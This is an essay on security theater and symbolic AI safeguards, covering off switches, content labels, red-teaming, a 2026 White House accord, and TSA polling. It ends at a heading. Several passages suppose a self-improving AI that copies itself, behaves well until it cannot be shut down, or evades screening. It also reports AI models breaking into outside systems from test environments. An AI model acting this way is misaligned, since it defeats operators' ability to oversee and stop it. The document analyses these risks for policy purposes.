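# Security Theater, Symbolic Hardening and False Reassurance About AI

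## What security theater is and why it might quiet demand for AI oversight

Security theater refers to measures that make people feel safer but add little or no protection. The American security technologist Bruce Schneier coined the term in 2003, and most people know it from complaints about airport screening after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The idea applies to AI because governments and companies have begun to protect the public against AI-assisted fraud, hacking and weapons-making, and some of these protections may be visible but easy to get around. If they reassure people anyway, the public might lose interest in rules on how companies build AI.

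That last step is a conjecture. It draws mostly on writing about terrorism and crime, and AI differs from both in ways that could strengthen or refute it.

### The feeling of security and the reality

Popik's *Security Theater* traces the phrase to Schneier's book *Beyond Fear*, which describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" and calls them palliative at best. Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defines theater by its purpose, as security "primarily designed" to make people feel more secure, while his *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) defines it by its effect, as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. One of Schneier's examples is the office lobby guard who looks at photo IDs, since nobody has explained how having one makes a visitor harmless. If the manager who hired the guard sincerely believes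 in the check, it might not count as theater under the 2007 definition, but it still would under the 2009 one. The later definition is more useful for a question about public opinion, where the effect is what matters, though it should be loosened to "little or no" protection because few measures do literally nothing.

The definition depends on a distinction between the reality of security and the feeling of security, which English calls by the same word. Schneier (2007), in *The Psychology of Security*, treats the reality as the probability of each harm and how far a countermeasure reduces it. Insurers routinely calculate this for burglary. The feeling is a person's psychological reaction to the risk and to the countermeasure, and two neighbors in the same situation can feel quite differently about it. Feeling and reality usually agree, but people can also feel secure when they aren't, or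 insecure when they are, which makes four possible combinations. The examples below adapt cases from Schneier's essays and from Schneier's 2010 talk, *The security mirage*.

| | Feels safe | Feels unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Is safe** | An audience in a hall whose roof meets a sound building code | A mother whose newborn leaves the room for a test, in a hospital where abductions almost never happen |
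| **Is unsafe** | A smoker who has grown used to the habit and plays down the danger | Someone who lives in a high-crime neighborhood and knows the crime rate |

Security theater makes people feel safer without making them safer. Other measures make people safer without their noticing, and Schneier remarks in the talk that there is no real word for these. His usual examples are intelligence work and police investigation, such as the work that caught a group in London planning to blow up aircraft with liquid explosives. He adds in *Beyond Security Theater* that such work makes poor television and does little to help politicians get re-elected. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer protections that people can see, and that incentive isn't specific to terrorism.

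A weak security measure counts as theater only if it also makes people feel safer. A useless measure that frightens people, or that nobody notices, doesn't qualify. Critics often skip this part of the definition. They tend to use the term as soon as they have shown that a protection is weak, and assume without evidence that it reassures people. Schneier is more careful in *The Psychology of Security*, where he allows that seeing other passengers take off their shoes might or might not make a traveler feel safer.

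### Medicine caps and leaky checkpoints

In 1982 someone put poison into bottles of the painkiller Tylenol and returned them to the shelf. People died, a few copycats followed, and manufacturers responded with the tamper-evident packaging that is now everywhere. The packaging is a poor barrier because a syringe can go straight through the seal. Schneier calls the caps "complete security theater" but still defends them, because buyers were far more frightened than the risk warranted and the caps brought their fear close to the level it did warrant.

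Schneier makes the same case for the electronic bracelets that set off an alarm if someone carries a baby out of a maternity ward. By his figures, about 233 infants were abducted in the United States over 22 years, with some 4 million births a year, or one abduction per 375,000 births. By comparison, one American infant in 145 dies. The bracelets do little about any danger worth worrying about, but they are cheap and let parents relax while a doctor has their baby. He argues that people make better choices about security when their feeling of safety matches the facts, and that it matters little whether this means feeling more safe or less.

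This was softer than Schneier's earlier view. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, recalls that Schneier used to condemn all security theater, and welcomes the change because frightened people make bad decisions, such as refusing to fly when flying is the safer way to travel. Glaskowsky also reports an objection from a member of Schneier's audience: if the danger later grows, people still reassured by the theater will underestimate it. Schneier himself defends theater only if it is cheap, accompanies real security and doesn't make people feel safer than they are. He says its usual users are politicians and companies who would like to skip the hard work.

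The defense is difficult to apply to AI. It works for maternity wards because somebody counted the abductions. Nobody has a comparable count for the worst AI harms, so nobody can show that the public's fear of them is too high or too low. The danger is also changing, which is the situation the objector described. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that new AI abilities have abruptly multiplied the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software. Even if the public had the right level of worry last year, that level could be wrong now.

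Weak measures that still deter careless attackers are not quite security theater. In *Why are We Spending $7 Billion on TSA?*, an essay on the American airport screening agency, Schneier (2015) wants enough screening to dissuade "the stupid or impulsive" and accepts that the rare capable terrorist will get past it or pick an easier target. In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (2015), he explains that a checkpoint that misses some weapons can still protect people because anyone caught with a gun faces the police and possible arrest, so even a moderate chance of getting caught ruins a plot. He would tolerate a checkpoint that missed one weapon in five, but not one that missed nineteen in twenty.

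Whether a measure is security theater depends on who the attackers are and what they lose when an attempt fails, as well as on the share of attacks it stops. With AI, attackers can lose almost nothing. A fraudster who has a language model write spear-phishing emails (messages tailored to one recipient to steal access to a system) can send a thousand more after a filter blocks the first thousand, with little risk of arrest. A block rate that would be respectable at an airport might be close to worthless against such phishing. The same protection can work well against amateurs and barely work against a well-funded group, so anyone who calls it theater ought to name the threat they have in mind.

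### Hardening society against AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) explain what protecting society involves, as opposed to controlling AI. They describe harm from AI as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, and a first harm follows and leads to wider damage. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or releasing it in stages, acts on the first two links. Adaptation, their term for protecting society, takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and acts on the later links. Against spear-phishing, for example, a company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognize such messages and restrict who may open sensitive files (defense), and plant false documents among the real ones so that what a thief steals and sells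 is worth less (remedy).

Societal hardening means making institutions, infrastructure and people harder for an AI system or its misusers to harm, as distinct from controlling how AI is developed. It is a mainstream aim. Casper and Mindermann, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, now list societal resilience as a main area of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control. Their examples include patching software flaws faster and screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls for stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats.

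Much of this would be real protection, but some would be symbolic hardening, which the public can see but which is weak against the threat its sponsors name. Bernardi and colleagues list public awareness campaigns among the possible defenses against AI-made election propaganda. A campaign that every voter saw, but that left voters no better at spotting a fake, would be symbolic hardening. It would become security theater only if it also made them feel safer. Keeping the two terms separate is useful because calling the campaign theater from the start assumes it had that effect, which only evidence about people can show.

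Perceived risk is how likely or serious people judge a harm to be, whatever the facts. False reassurance is a fall in perceived risk that is larger than the fall in actual risk. The medicine caps produced false reassurance by this definition, because they reduced fear a lot but barely reduced the danger. This was benign, since buyers' perception of the risk became more accurate. Whether false reassurance hurts anyone depends on how people's initial perception of the risk compared with the actual risk.

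Demand for oversight means both public support for binding rules on AI development and how much people care about the issue. A voter may keep telling pollsters that the government should license AI developers but stop thinking about the subject at election time. Reassurance could make such voters pay less attention to the issue without changing the polling figures.

Hardening would raise no worry about oversight if everyone saw it as an addition to oversight. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controls on AI itself, but others offer it more as a replacement. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against broad restrictions on what AI companies may release. They write that such restrictions burden firms that are not directly responsible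 for the misuse, cut the public off from beneficial tools, and rely on a single chokepoint that will fail once capable models become cheap to train. Resilience spreads defenses across society and costs the AI companies nothing.

Kapoor and Narayanan want heavy spending on defenses that work, in places such as hospitals, schools and power grids, and they complain that governments have not done it. But a politician could adopt their argument without the spending. A well-publicized program of weak protections would then get the attention in public debate that oversight might have had.

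### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the worry about symbolic hardening has four premises.

1. People notice the measure and feel safer.
2. They cannot tell that it is weak.
3. Feeling safer, they ask for less oversight of AI development.
4. The weaker demand changes policy.

The conclusion holds only if all four steps hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The effect can also shrink from one step to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an announcement lowers perceived risk by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that each point of perceived risk adds 0.2 points of support for regulation. Support then falls by 2 points, which few legislators would notice.

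The chain starts with a reassurance effect, in which a visible protection lowers perceived risk because it signals that somebody is dealing with the danger. Much hardening, such as software patching, happens out of sight, so it cannot reassure anyone until someone publicizes it.

In *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, Schneier (2008) argues that people's ability to see through a weak measure depends on whether they have had enough good and bad examples to learn from and whether strong emotion clouds their judgment. If a salesman promotes a new burglar alarm, people can soon tell from crime rates whether it works. If he promotes a national antiterrorism system, and there were no attacks before it and none after, nobody can say whether it worked. In his 2010 talk, Schneier adds that people mostly judge technology by proxy, as he did when he boarded a plane without inspecting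 it and relied on someone else to have done so.

If the same is true of AI, how well people can judge a safeguard would depend on the harm it is meant to prevent. AI-assisted phone scams are common, so customers may well learn from experience whether their bank's safeguards work. A defense against an AI-assisted pandemic has no track record, and ten years without such a pandemic would be consistent with a good defense, a useless one, or a danger that never existed. People are therefore most likely to misjudge protections against rare and extreme harms, which are also the harms that advocates of strict oversight tend to stress. Schneier holds that missing information can always explain why people misjudge how well a countermeasure works. If he is right, published test results could prevent these misjudgments, provided that people hear of the results and trust whoever ran the tests.

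The intuitive step from feeling safer to wanting less oversight may be the weakest part of the argument, because fear is only one reason to want rules. People may also distrust AI companies, worry about their jobs, or think that whoever creates a danger should bear the burden of it. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose such restrictions, grant that they are "morally satisfying" because the burden falls on the companies that create the risks. Defending a power station better does not remove that motive. However, demand for oversight can also fall without any change in fear, since people may conclude that the government has done enough and turn their attention elsewhere. More generally, when support for a stronger policy falls because a weaker measure exists or is on offer, the effect is called crowding out.

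Finally, calming the public makes a difference only if legislators respond to what the public wants, or at least to how loudly it demands it. If companies and officials would have settled AI policy among themselves anyway, a calmer public changes little. The political scientist Murray Edelman suggested something related, that symbols can quiet the public while organized interests get what they want.

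Someone who thinks the public greatly overestimates the danger of AI, and that oversight would do more harm than good, could accept all four premises and welcome the result, viewing symbolic hardening much as Schneier views the medicine caps. The premises describe what would happen, but calling it a loss is a further claim that depends on the value of the oversight that was given up.

### Rival predictions and how surveys test them

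Visible protections might alarm people instead of calming them. This alarm effect occurs when a protection raises perceived risk by signaling that a danger exists. For example, someone who has never thought about AI-designed viruses may first hear of them from the announcement of a defense against them. The first link in the chain, from visible protection to lower perceived risk, then fails, and demand for oversight probably goes up.

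Crowding in, where support for a stronger policy rises because a weaker measure exists or is offered, breaks the chain at a later step. The weaker measure may persuade people that the problem is real and that government can act on it. Support can rise this way even if people are no more afraid than before.

It is also quite possible that security theater has little effect on demand for AI oversight. People miss most announcements and forget many of the rest, and their opinion of AI companies may already be too firm for one more program to change.

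Both alarm and crowding in raise demand, so researchers have to ask about perceived risk as well as support for regulation to tell them apart. An average effect near zero may mean that nobody reacted, or that the security measure calmed some people and frightened about as many others.

Much of the evidence on such questions comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. One group might read about a new AI safeguard while another reads nothing. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the text. These experiments reveal less about how people respond after living with a protection for years, since most participants answer minutes after reading a paragraph.

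Researchers usually report the differences in percentage points or standard deviations. Percentage points measure the gap between two percentages. If support for a law falls from 60 percent to 54 percent, it has dropped by 6 percentage points, or 10 percent of its earlier level. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and reporting effects in standard deviations lets readers compare studies that used different scales. If answers on a 100-point scale of worry have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a shift of 5 points, which social scientists would ordinarily call small.

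## Which protections against AI have been called theater

How strong a protection is depends on the threat, and the threats from AI differ enormously. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. This is a real obstacle to someone who has an AI system's advice on building a biological weapon but can't make the DNA. It would be a much smaller obstacle to a hypothetical AI that rapidly redesigns itself to be more capable and tries to take power from people. That AI could look for whatever the screening misses, talk someone into helping, or choose a path to power that needs no DNA.

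Software patching is similar. Many criminals break into computers through known flaws, and a company that installs fixes promptly shuts them out. But nobody can patch a flaw that no defender knows about, and an AI system that found new flaws faster than people could fix them would always have some to use. A government that funds faster patching and says this will reduce cybercrime is offering real protection, but the program becomes symbolic hardening if the government presents it as the answer to an AI that might escape human control.

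Part of the difference comes from how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose a defense stops nine attempts in ten. An attacker who risks only one attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts without getting caught has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Two more layers of the same strength would cut that to about 2 percent, but only if the layers fail independently. A capable enough attacker may have a single skill that defeats all three, such as impersonating the staff who run them.

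### What four visible measures would stop

An emergency off switch lets an operator halt a model quickly, for example by cutting power to the computers that run it. It controls AI directly, so it isn't hardening in the strict sense, though the public may well see it as the most obvious protection. It works if the faulty system runs in a known data center and doesn't resist, and if somebody notices the fault in time. It doesn't stop copies running elsewhere. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable computers can run it, and no single switch can turn off all those machines. A system seeking control would have reason to copy itself before anyone became suspicious, or to behave well until hospitals and banks depended on it too much for anyone to shut it down.

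Labels on AI content identify pictures, recordings and text made by a machine. They work when the maker wants to be honest, or uses a mainstream tool and doesn't remove the label it adds. A fraudster who clones a voice for a phone scam will use a tool that adds no label. Widespread labeling could help the fraudster if people came to assume that unlabeled content was genuine. Labels also offer no protection against an AI that breaks into computers.

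In a public drill, a hospital might practice a day without its computers, or a city might rehearse a long power cut. Drills can speed up recovery from an attack if the organizers record what went wrong and someone fixes it, but they don't prevent attacks. Emergency plans also tend to rely on outside help, such as a neighboring hospital that takes in patients. An attack on many hospitals at once, which AI might make cheaper, would remove that help, so a drill at one hospital is poor preparation for it.

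Cyber defense programs, in which a government pays for better security at hospitals, power companies and water utilities, probably protect more than the other three. Criminals after money tend to pick easy targets, so even modest improvements help whoever makes them, although some of the crime moves to less protected victims. A foreign intelligence service set on getting into one particular power company won't give up so easily. Against a self-improving system, much would depend on whether defenders had AI of comparable ability and could find and fix the flaws first.

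A measure that would eventually fail against such a system can still be worth having. If good cyber defenses delayed the system by a week, or forced it to act in ways that were easier to detect, its operators would have a better chance of noticing and shutting it down. But the delay is useful only if somebody has the authority and the means to act during that week. People who hear that the government has hardened the power grid can't tell from that whether anybody has them.

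### What the White House accord commits its signers to

The largest recent dispute over whether a protection is empty concerns a promise by AI companies about how they develop AI. Such a promise isn't societal hardening either, but it could calm the public in the same way.

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the terms. A company that trains frontier models, the most capable ones, should have four layers of control:

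- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical dangers, and they should keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
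- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The clause about break-ins was a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outsiders' systems from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though the text allows for laws that might one day codify the measures. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

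The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The right-hand column below shows what the announced terms seem to leave up to the companies.

| Date | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
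| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor has to finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The dates in the timeline |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the standards are |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the committee actually meets |

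The word "aim" in the last row comes from the White House statement, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The statement names SpaceX where the reports from September name xAI. Stan's article appeared on December 6, 2026, more than three weeks before the first deadline, so nobody could yet say whether the companies would meet it.

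### The case against the accord and the case for it

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator who writes for the Brookings Institution, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Scope matters because a company could hire a respected auditor and ask only whether its staff follow the company's own written procedures. The auditor could honestly report that they do, and the company could then point to an outside audit even though nobody had examined whether the procedures were any good.

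Other critics go further. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm, Duball reports. Common Dreams used one critic's phrase as its headline, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is milder and argues that the accord can work if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it up.

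The libertarian Cato Institute has published a more favorable assessment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which uses another name for the framework, Londoño (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but holds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. There is a reasonable argument for this view. Congress has not agreed on a law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The six competitors that accept the framework's four layers now have at least a common outline that legislators could later turn into law.

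The accord's backers disagree on how much it achieves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", and Duball quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg using the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The public would be falsely reassured if it adopts Sacks's view while the companies do no more than the minimum, but if it adopts Amodei's, the accord could keep up the pressure for something stronger.

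All these objections concern how strong the accord is, not whether it makes people feel safer. Polls taken around the signing are more direct evidence on the second question than any reading of the text. Londoño doubts that people are so easy to calm. *Cato's Londoño*, a Cato Institute notice about another of his articles, says in its headline that a voluntary and unpublished framework for testing AI "Won't Reassure Anyone".

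### How companies kept their 2023 promises

American AI companies had already made similar promises in 2023, when the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading developers, including security testing before release and the protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behavior.

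OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero in this category because they disclosed nothing the rubric could credit, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent (16 × 17 ÷ 5). Disclosure about weight security is important because a thief who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't shut it down.

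However, these scores measure disclosure. A company with superb security gets zero if it publishes nothing about it, while one that describes its precautions at length could score well even if they fail in practice. Basu and Duball both later relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives passed over internal warnings about security months before the company's models hacked outside systems. This doesn't make the 83 percent wrong, since Wang and colleagues were measuring disclosure, but the figure offers little reassurance about security itself.

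Wang and colleagues mainly recommended that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, without being asked and in a form that others can verify. The 2026 accord only partly follows this recommendation. It adds outside auditors, but they report to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers that Mascellino describes do not include publication. They also do not include the protection of model weights, where the companies had scored worst. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among the accord's six signers. Wang and colleagues also complained that some of the 2023 commitments were underspecified, which is close to Wheeler's objection to the new ones.

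### Red-teaming and the case for outside audits

The protection most explicitly called theater is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults before others exploit them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviewed recent cases from the AI industry and the research literature. It found that the exercises called red-teaming differed widely in their purpose, what the testers examined, the setting, and what the developer did with the results. The public therefore learns almost nothing from a bare announcement that experts have red-teamed a model.

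Feffer and colleagues consider red-teaming a valuable idea and allow that companies may use it well in private, but they say that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on security theater. They offer a list of questions that anyone planning or reporting a red-teaming exercise should answer. Company practice has changed since 2024, but the argument depends on a limit of testing that better technique can't remove entirely.

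Red-teaming is much better at finding faults in a model than at showing that it has none. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 requests, chosen at random from the kind that users send, and get no dangerous answers. They can then be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of tries). If users send a million such requests a day, a perfect test result is still consistent with nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The estimate also doesn't cover attackers, who look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random.

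Outside audits are the usual remedy, and they answer part of the complaint. If an auditor chooses the tests, sees what the company keeps secret and reports findings that the company can't edit, then an outsider has checked the company's claim that it tested a model. An auditor can also examine what a company has good reason to keep secret, such as how it guards its weights, and publish only whether the protection meets a standard. A competent auditor could find out whether the eleven zeros for weight security reflect bad security or only a lack of disclosure.

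But an audit can also be theater, particularly if the company chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and writes the standard. One proposal is for the industry to write a common standard. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. That authority can fine or expel brokers, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without similar powers would be much weaker than the comparison suggests. When AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared standards process earlier in the year, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting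 if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

Another option is for the government to do the testing or to require it. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, argues that voluntary review won't last and that a model that fails should not reach the public. It calls for vetting that is mandatory and transparent, covers a model's risks as a whole, continues as models change, and leaves room for competition. The obvious candidate to do the testing is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Third Way considers its $15 million budget too small. Its independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the department's AI safety center, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Trump has told reporters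 that these models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. If he is right, the outside auditors in his accord will struggle.

### Telling theater from an early measure

Most real protections start out weak, so weakness alone can't be the test. Building codes and financial audits took a long time to become strict, and a critic who called every first attempt theater would have been wrong about many of them. Four questions help to separate an early measure from an empty one:

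1. Which threat is the measure supposed to stop, and would it stop an attacker of that kind?
2. What would show that it had failed, and can anyone other than its sponsor find out?
3. Does a failure cost the sponsor anything, or at least force a repair?
4. Have the sponsors committed themselves to a stronger version by some date?

Even a public drill that goes badly does well on these questions if it ends with a published list of faults and a date for repairing them, rather than just a press conference. Red-teaming passes if the developer says what the testers looked for, lets someone outside see the results and delays the release when the results are bad.

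The accord names its threats fairly clearly, and in early 2027 outsiders can check whether each company has hired an auditor, if the companies disclose whom they hired. But companies that fail face no penalty beyond embarrassment, and the accord sets dates for putting the controls in place but none for showing that they work. It therefore looks more unfinished than empty. If the auditors have been working for a year and none of their findings are public, Wheeler's reading will be hard to dispute.

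## Airport security after 2001 and public fear of terrorism

Schneier says he invented the term "security theater" specifically to describe the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport checkpoints (Rahmanan, 2026, *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*). If visible protection calms people and makes them ask for less, there should be evidence of it after a quarter-century of airport screening. There is much better evidence that the screening is weak than that it reassured anyone, and none of the evidence concerns AI.

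### What changed at the airports

Congress created the TSA on November 19, 2001, and ordered two changes that travelers would notice: federal employees had to take over passenger screening at all 429 commercial airports within a year, and airports had to screen every checked bag by the end of 2002. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) reports that about 16,200 private screeners worked at airports before the attacks, and that the TSA had hired 56,000 by the end of 2002. It also reports that training for X-ray operators rose from about 12 hours to a required minimum of more than 100. Before the attacks, 5 percent of checked bags were screened, and by January 2003 machines checked more than 90 percent for explosives.

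Other measures followed particular plots. After a passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoes in December 2001, screeners began asking people to take theirs off. Restrictions on liquids followed the London plot of 2006.

Schneier told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they need to fight back. Before 2001, the usual advice was to cooperate with hijackers, because people thought they wanted to negotiate. Someone who smuggles a knife aboard now has to get past the passengers and through a locked door, so even a checkpoint that finds every knife adds little protection against a repeat of September 11. Checkpoints matter more against bombs, which a locked door can't stop. Other experts in Rahmanan's article disagree with Schneier about how much of the other changes is theater.

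Some TSA programs had few defenders outside the agency. *TSA* (Roth, 2015), testimony to Congress by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, describes one that employed more than 2,800 officers to watch passengers for signs of stress or deception. The program cost about $878 million between 2007 and 2012. Congress's auditors reviewed more than 400 studies and concluded that these signs might not identify dangerous people.

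### What undercover testers got through

In June 2015, The Washington Times (2015) and other outlets reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests with banned weapons and simulated explosives, a failure rate of 96 percent. With only 70 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88 to 99 percent, but even 88 percent is worse than the 20 percent that Schneier was willing to tolerate.

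Roth gave no figure in his public testimony because the results are classified. He said that his office had tested eight airports of different sizes, that the testers were auditors with no special training, and that the results were consistent everywhere. "We found layers of security simply missing," he told Congress. The TSA replied, as quoted in Techdirt's *TSA*, that the tests covered only "a discrete segment" of its work and that the system as a whole remained effective. Roth's testimony contradicts the first claim, since he had designed the tests to cover the whole checkpoint, including machines, procedures and staff. But the agency was partly right, because sending auditors through a checkpoint with fake bombs doesn't test police intelligence or the cockpit door.

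Tests before and after 2015 also found serious weaknesses. At a hearing in November 2015, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives recalled a leaked 2007 report that screeners had missed dangerous materials 75 percent of the time. Roth had also found in 2014 that checked-baggage screening was no better than in 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment. After the next major round of tests, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted an anonymous source who said a failure rate of 80 percent was "in the ballpark". CBS News put the rate at more than 70 percent, according to *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2017). This might be an improvement on 96 percent, but nobody outside the government can check whether the tests were equally hard. Repairs were also slow. At a 2019 House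 hearing, a member complained that by September 2018 the TSA had formally resolved none of the nine vulnerabilities that covert tests had identified since 2015.

The checkpoint was weak but probably still had some value. These tests measure how often it catches someone who tries to get through, not how many people it discourages from trying. Roth himself thought there was no easy substitute for the checkpoint, because intelligence agencies often don't know who the attackers are. They had not known about 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers.

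### Did Americans worry less?

Gallup has asked Americans since 1995 how worried they are that they or a family member will become a victim of terrorism. The table shows answers to that question and two others from Gallup's *Terrorism*, a collection of its polls on the subject. The other two questions are how confident people are that the government can protect citizens from terrorism, and whether it should take all steps to prevent terrorism even if that violates civil liberties. The figures for early 2002 come from three polls between January and March.

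| Date | Very or somewhat worried | A great deal or fair amount of confidence | Take all steps, even if liberties violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 24% | – | – |
| September 2001 | 58% | 88% | – |
| Early 2002 | 35% | 82% | 47% |
| September 2002 | 38% | 80% | 33% |
| August 2003 | 41% | 76% | 29% |
| August 2011 | 36% | 75% | 25% |
| June 2015 | 49% | 67% | 30% |
| August 2021 | 36% | 59% | – |

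Worry about terrorism fell a long way after the attacks, but too early for the new screening to explain it. It fell from 59 percent in early October 2001 to 35 percent in late November, a week after Congress created the TSA and months before any federal screener started work. Some visible precautions already in place, such as extra searches at the gate, may have helped. The absence of a second big attack and the war in Afghanistan may have helped too, since the share of Americans who thought the United States and its allies were winning against terrorism rose from 42 percent in October to 64 percent in December.

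The main changes at airports came between April 30, 2002, when the first federal screeners began work in Baltimore, and the end of that year. In the last poll before this period, 35 percent of respondents were worried about terrorism, and in the first poll after it, 39 percent were. The increase is small enough to be chance, but there is little sign in these polls that the changes reassured people.

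In a Cato Institute paper, John Mueller and Mark Stewart report that the share of Americans who worry about terrorism has stayed around 40 percent since the end of 2001, even though the United States spent well over $1 trillion extra on domestic security in that period. They conclude that these efforts "have utterly failed to make people feel safer." The low risk hasn't calmed people either. By their estimate, terrorists have killed about one in 50 million Americans per year inside the country since 2001, while car crashes kill one in 8,200 per year. Mueller and Stewart think the fear lasts because people see Islamist terrorism as part of a large, hostile foreign conspiracy, much as they saw domestic communism during the Cold War. Such an enemy never quite goes away, so no amount of security can prove that the danger is over.

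Their conclusion is too strong in one respect. Steady levels of worry don't show that security had no effect, because worry might have been higher without it. Answers to other questions also changed more. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about terrorism fell from 49 percent in 2002 to 34 percent in 2013, before the rise of the Islamic State pushed it to 51 percent in 2015. And 40 percent is not unusually high. In April 1995, just after the Oklahoma City bombing, 42 percent were worried about becoming victims, so the 24 percent recorded in April 2000 may be the unusual figure.

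The question about victims also covers every kind of terrorism, while airport checkpoints mostly protect airplanes. Polls about flying are more favorable to the TSA. In July 2012, Gallup found that a slight majority of Americans rated the agency's work positively and that most thought its procedures were at least somewhat effective at preventing terrorism. People who had flown recently were slightly more positive than those who hadn't, though people who distrust airport security may fly less. Blalock and colleagues mention several surveys in which travelers said the new measures made them feel safer. In one from 2004, 59 percent said they felt safer with federal screeners than with private ones, but that figure comes from a press release by a union of federal employees.

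Both kinds of poll may be right, because a traveler can feel safer with a checkpoint than without one and still be as worried about terrorism as before. In August 2006, after nearly five years of stricter screening, 66 percent of Americans thought it likely that terrorists would smuggle explosives onto an airplane, while only 37 percent thought it likely that they would crash a hijacked plane into a building. News of the liquids plot had just come out, which surely raised the first figure. Even so, most people evidently did not believe that checkpoints would keep bombs off planes.

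### What passengers did

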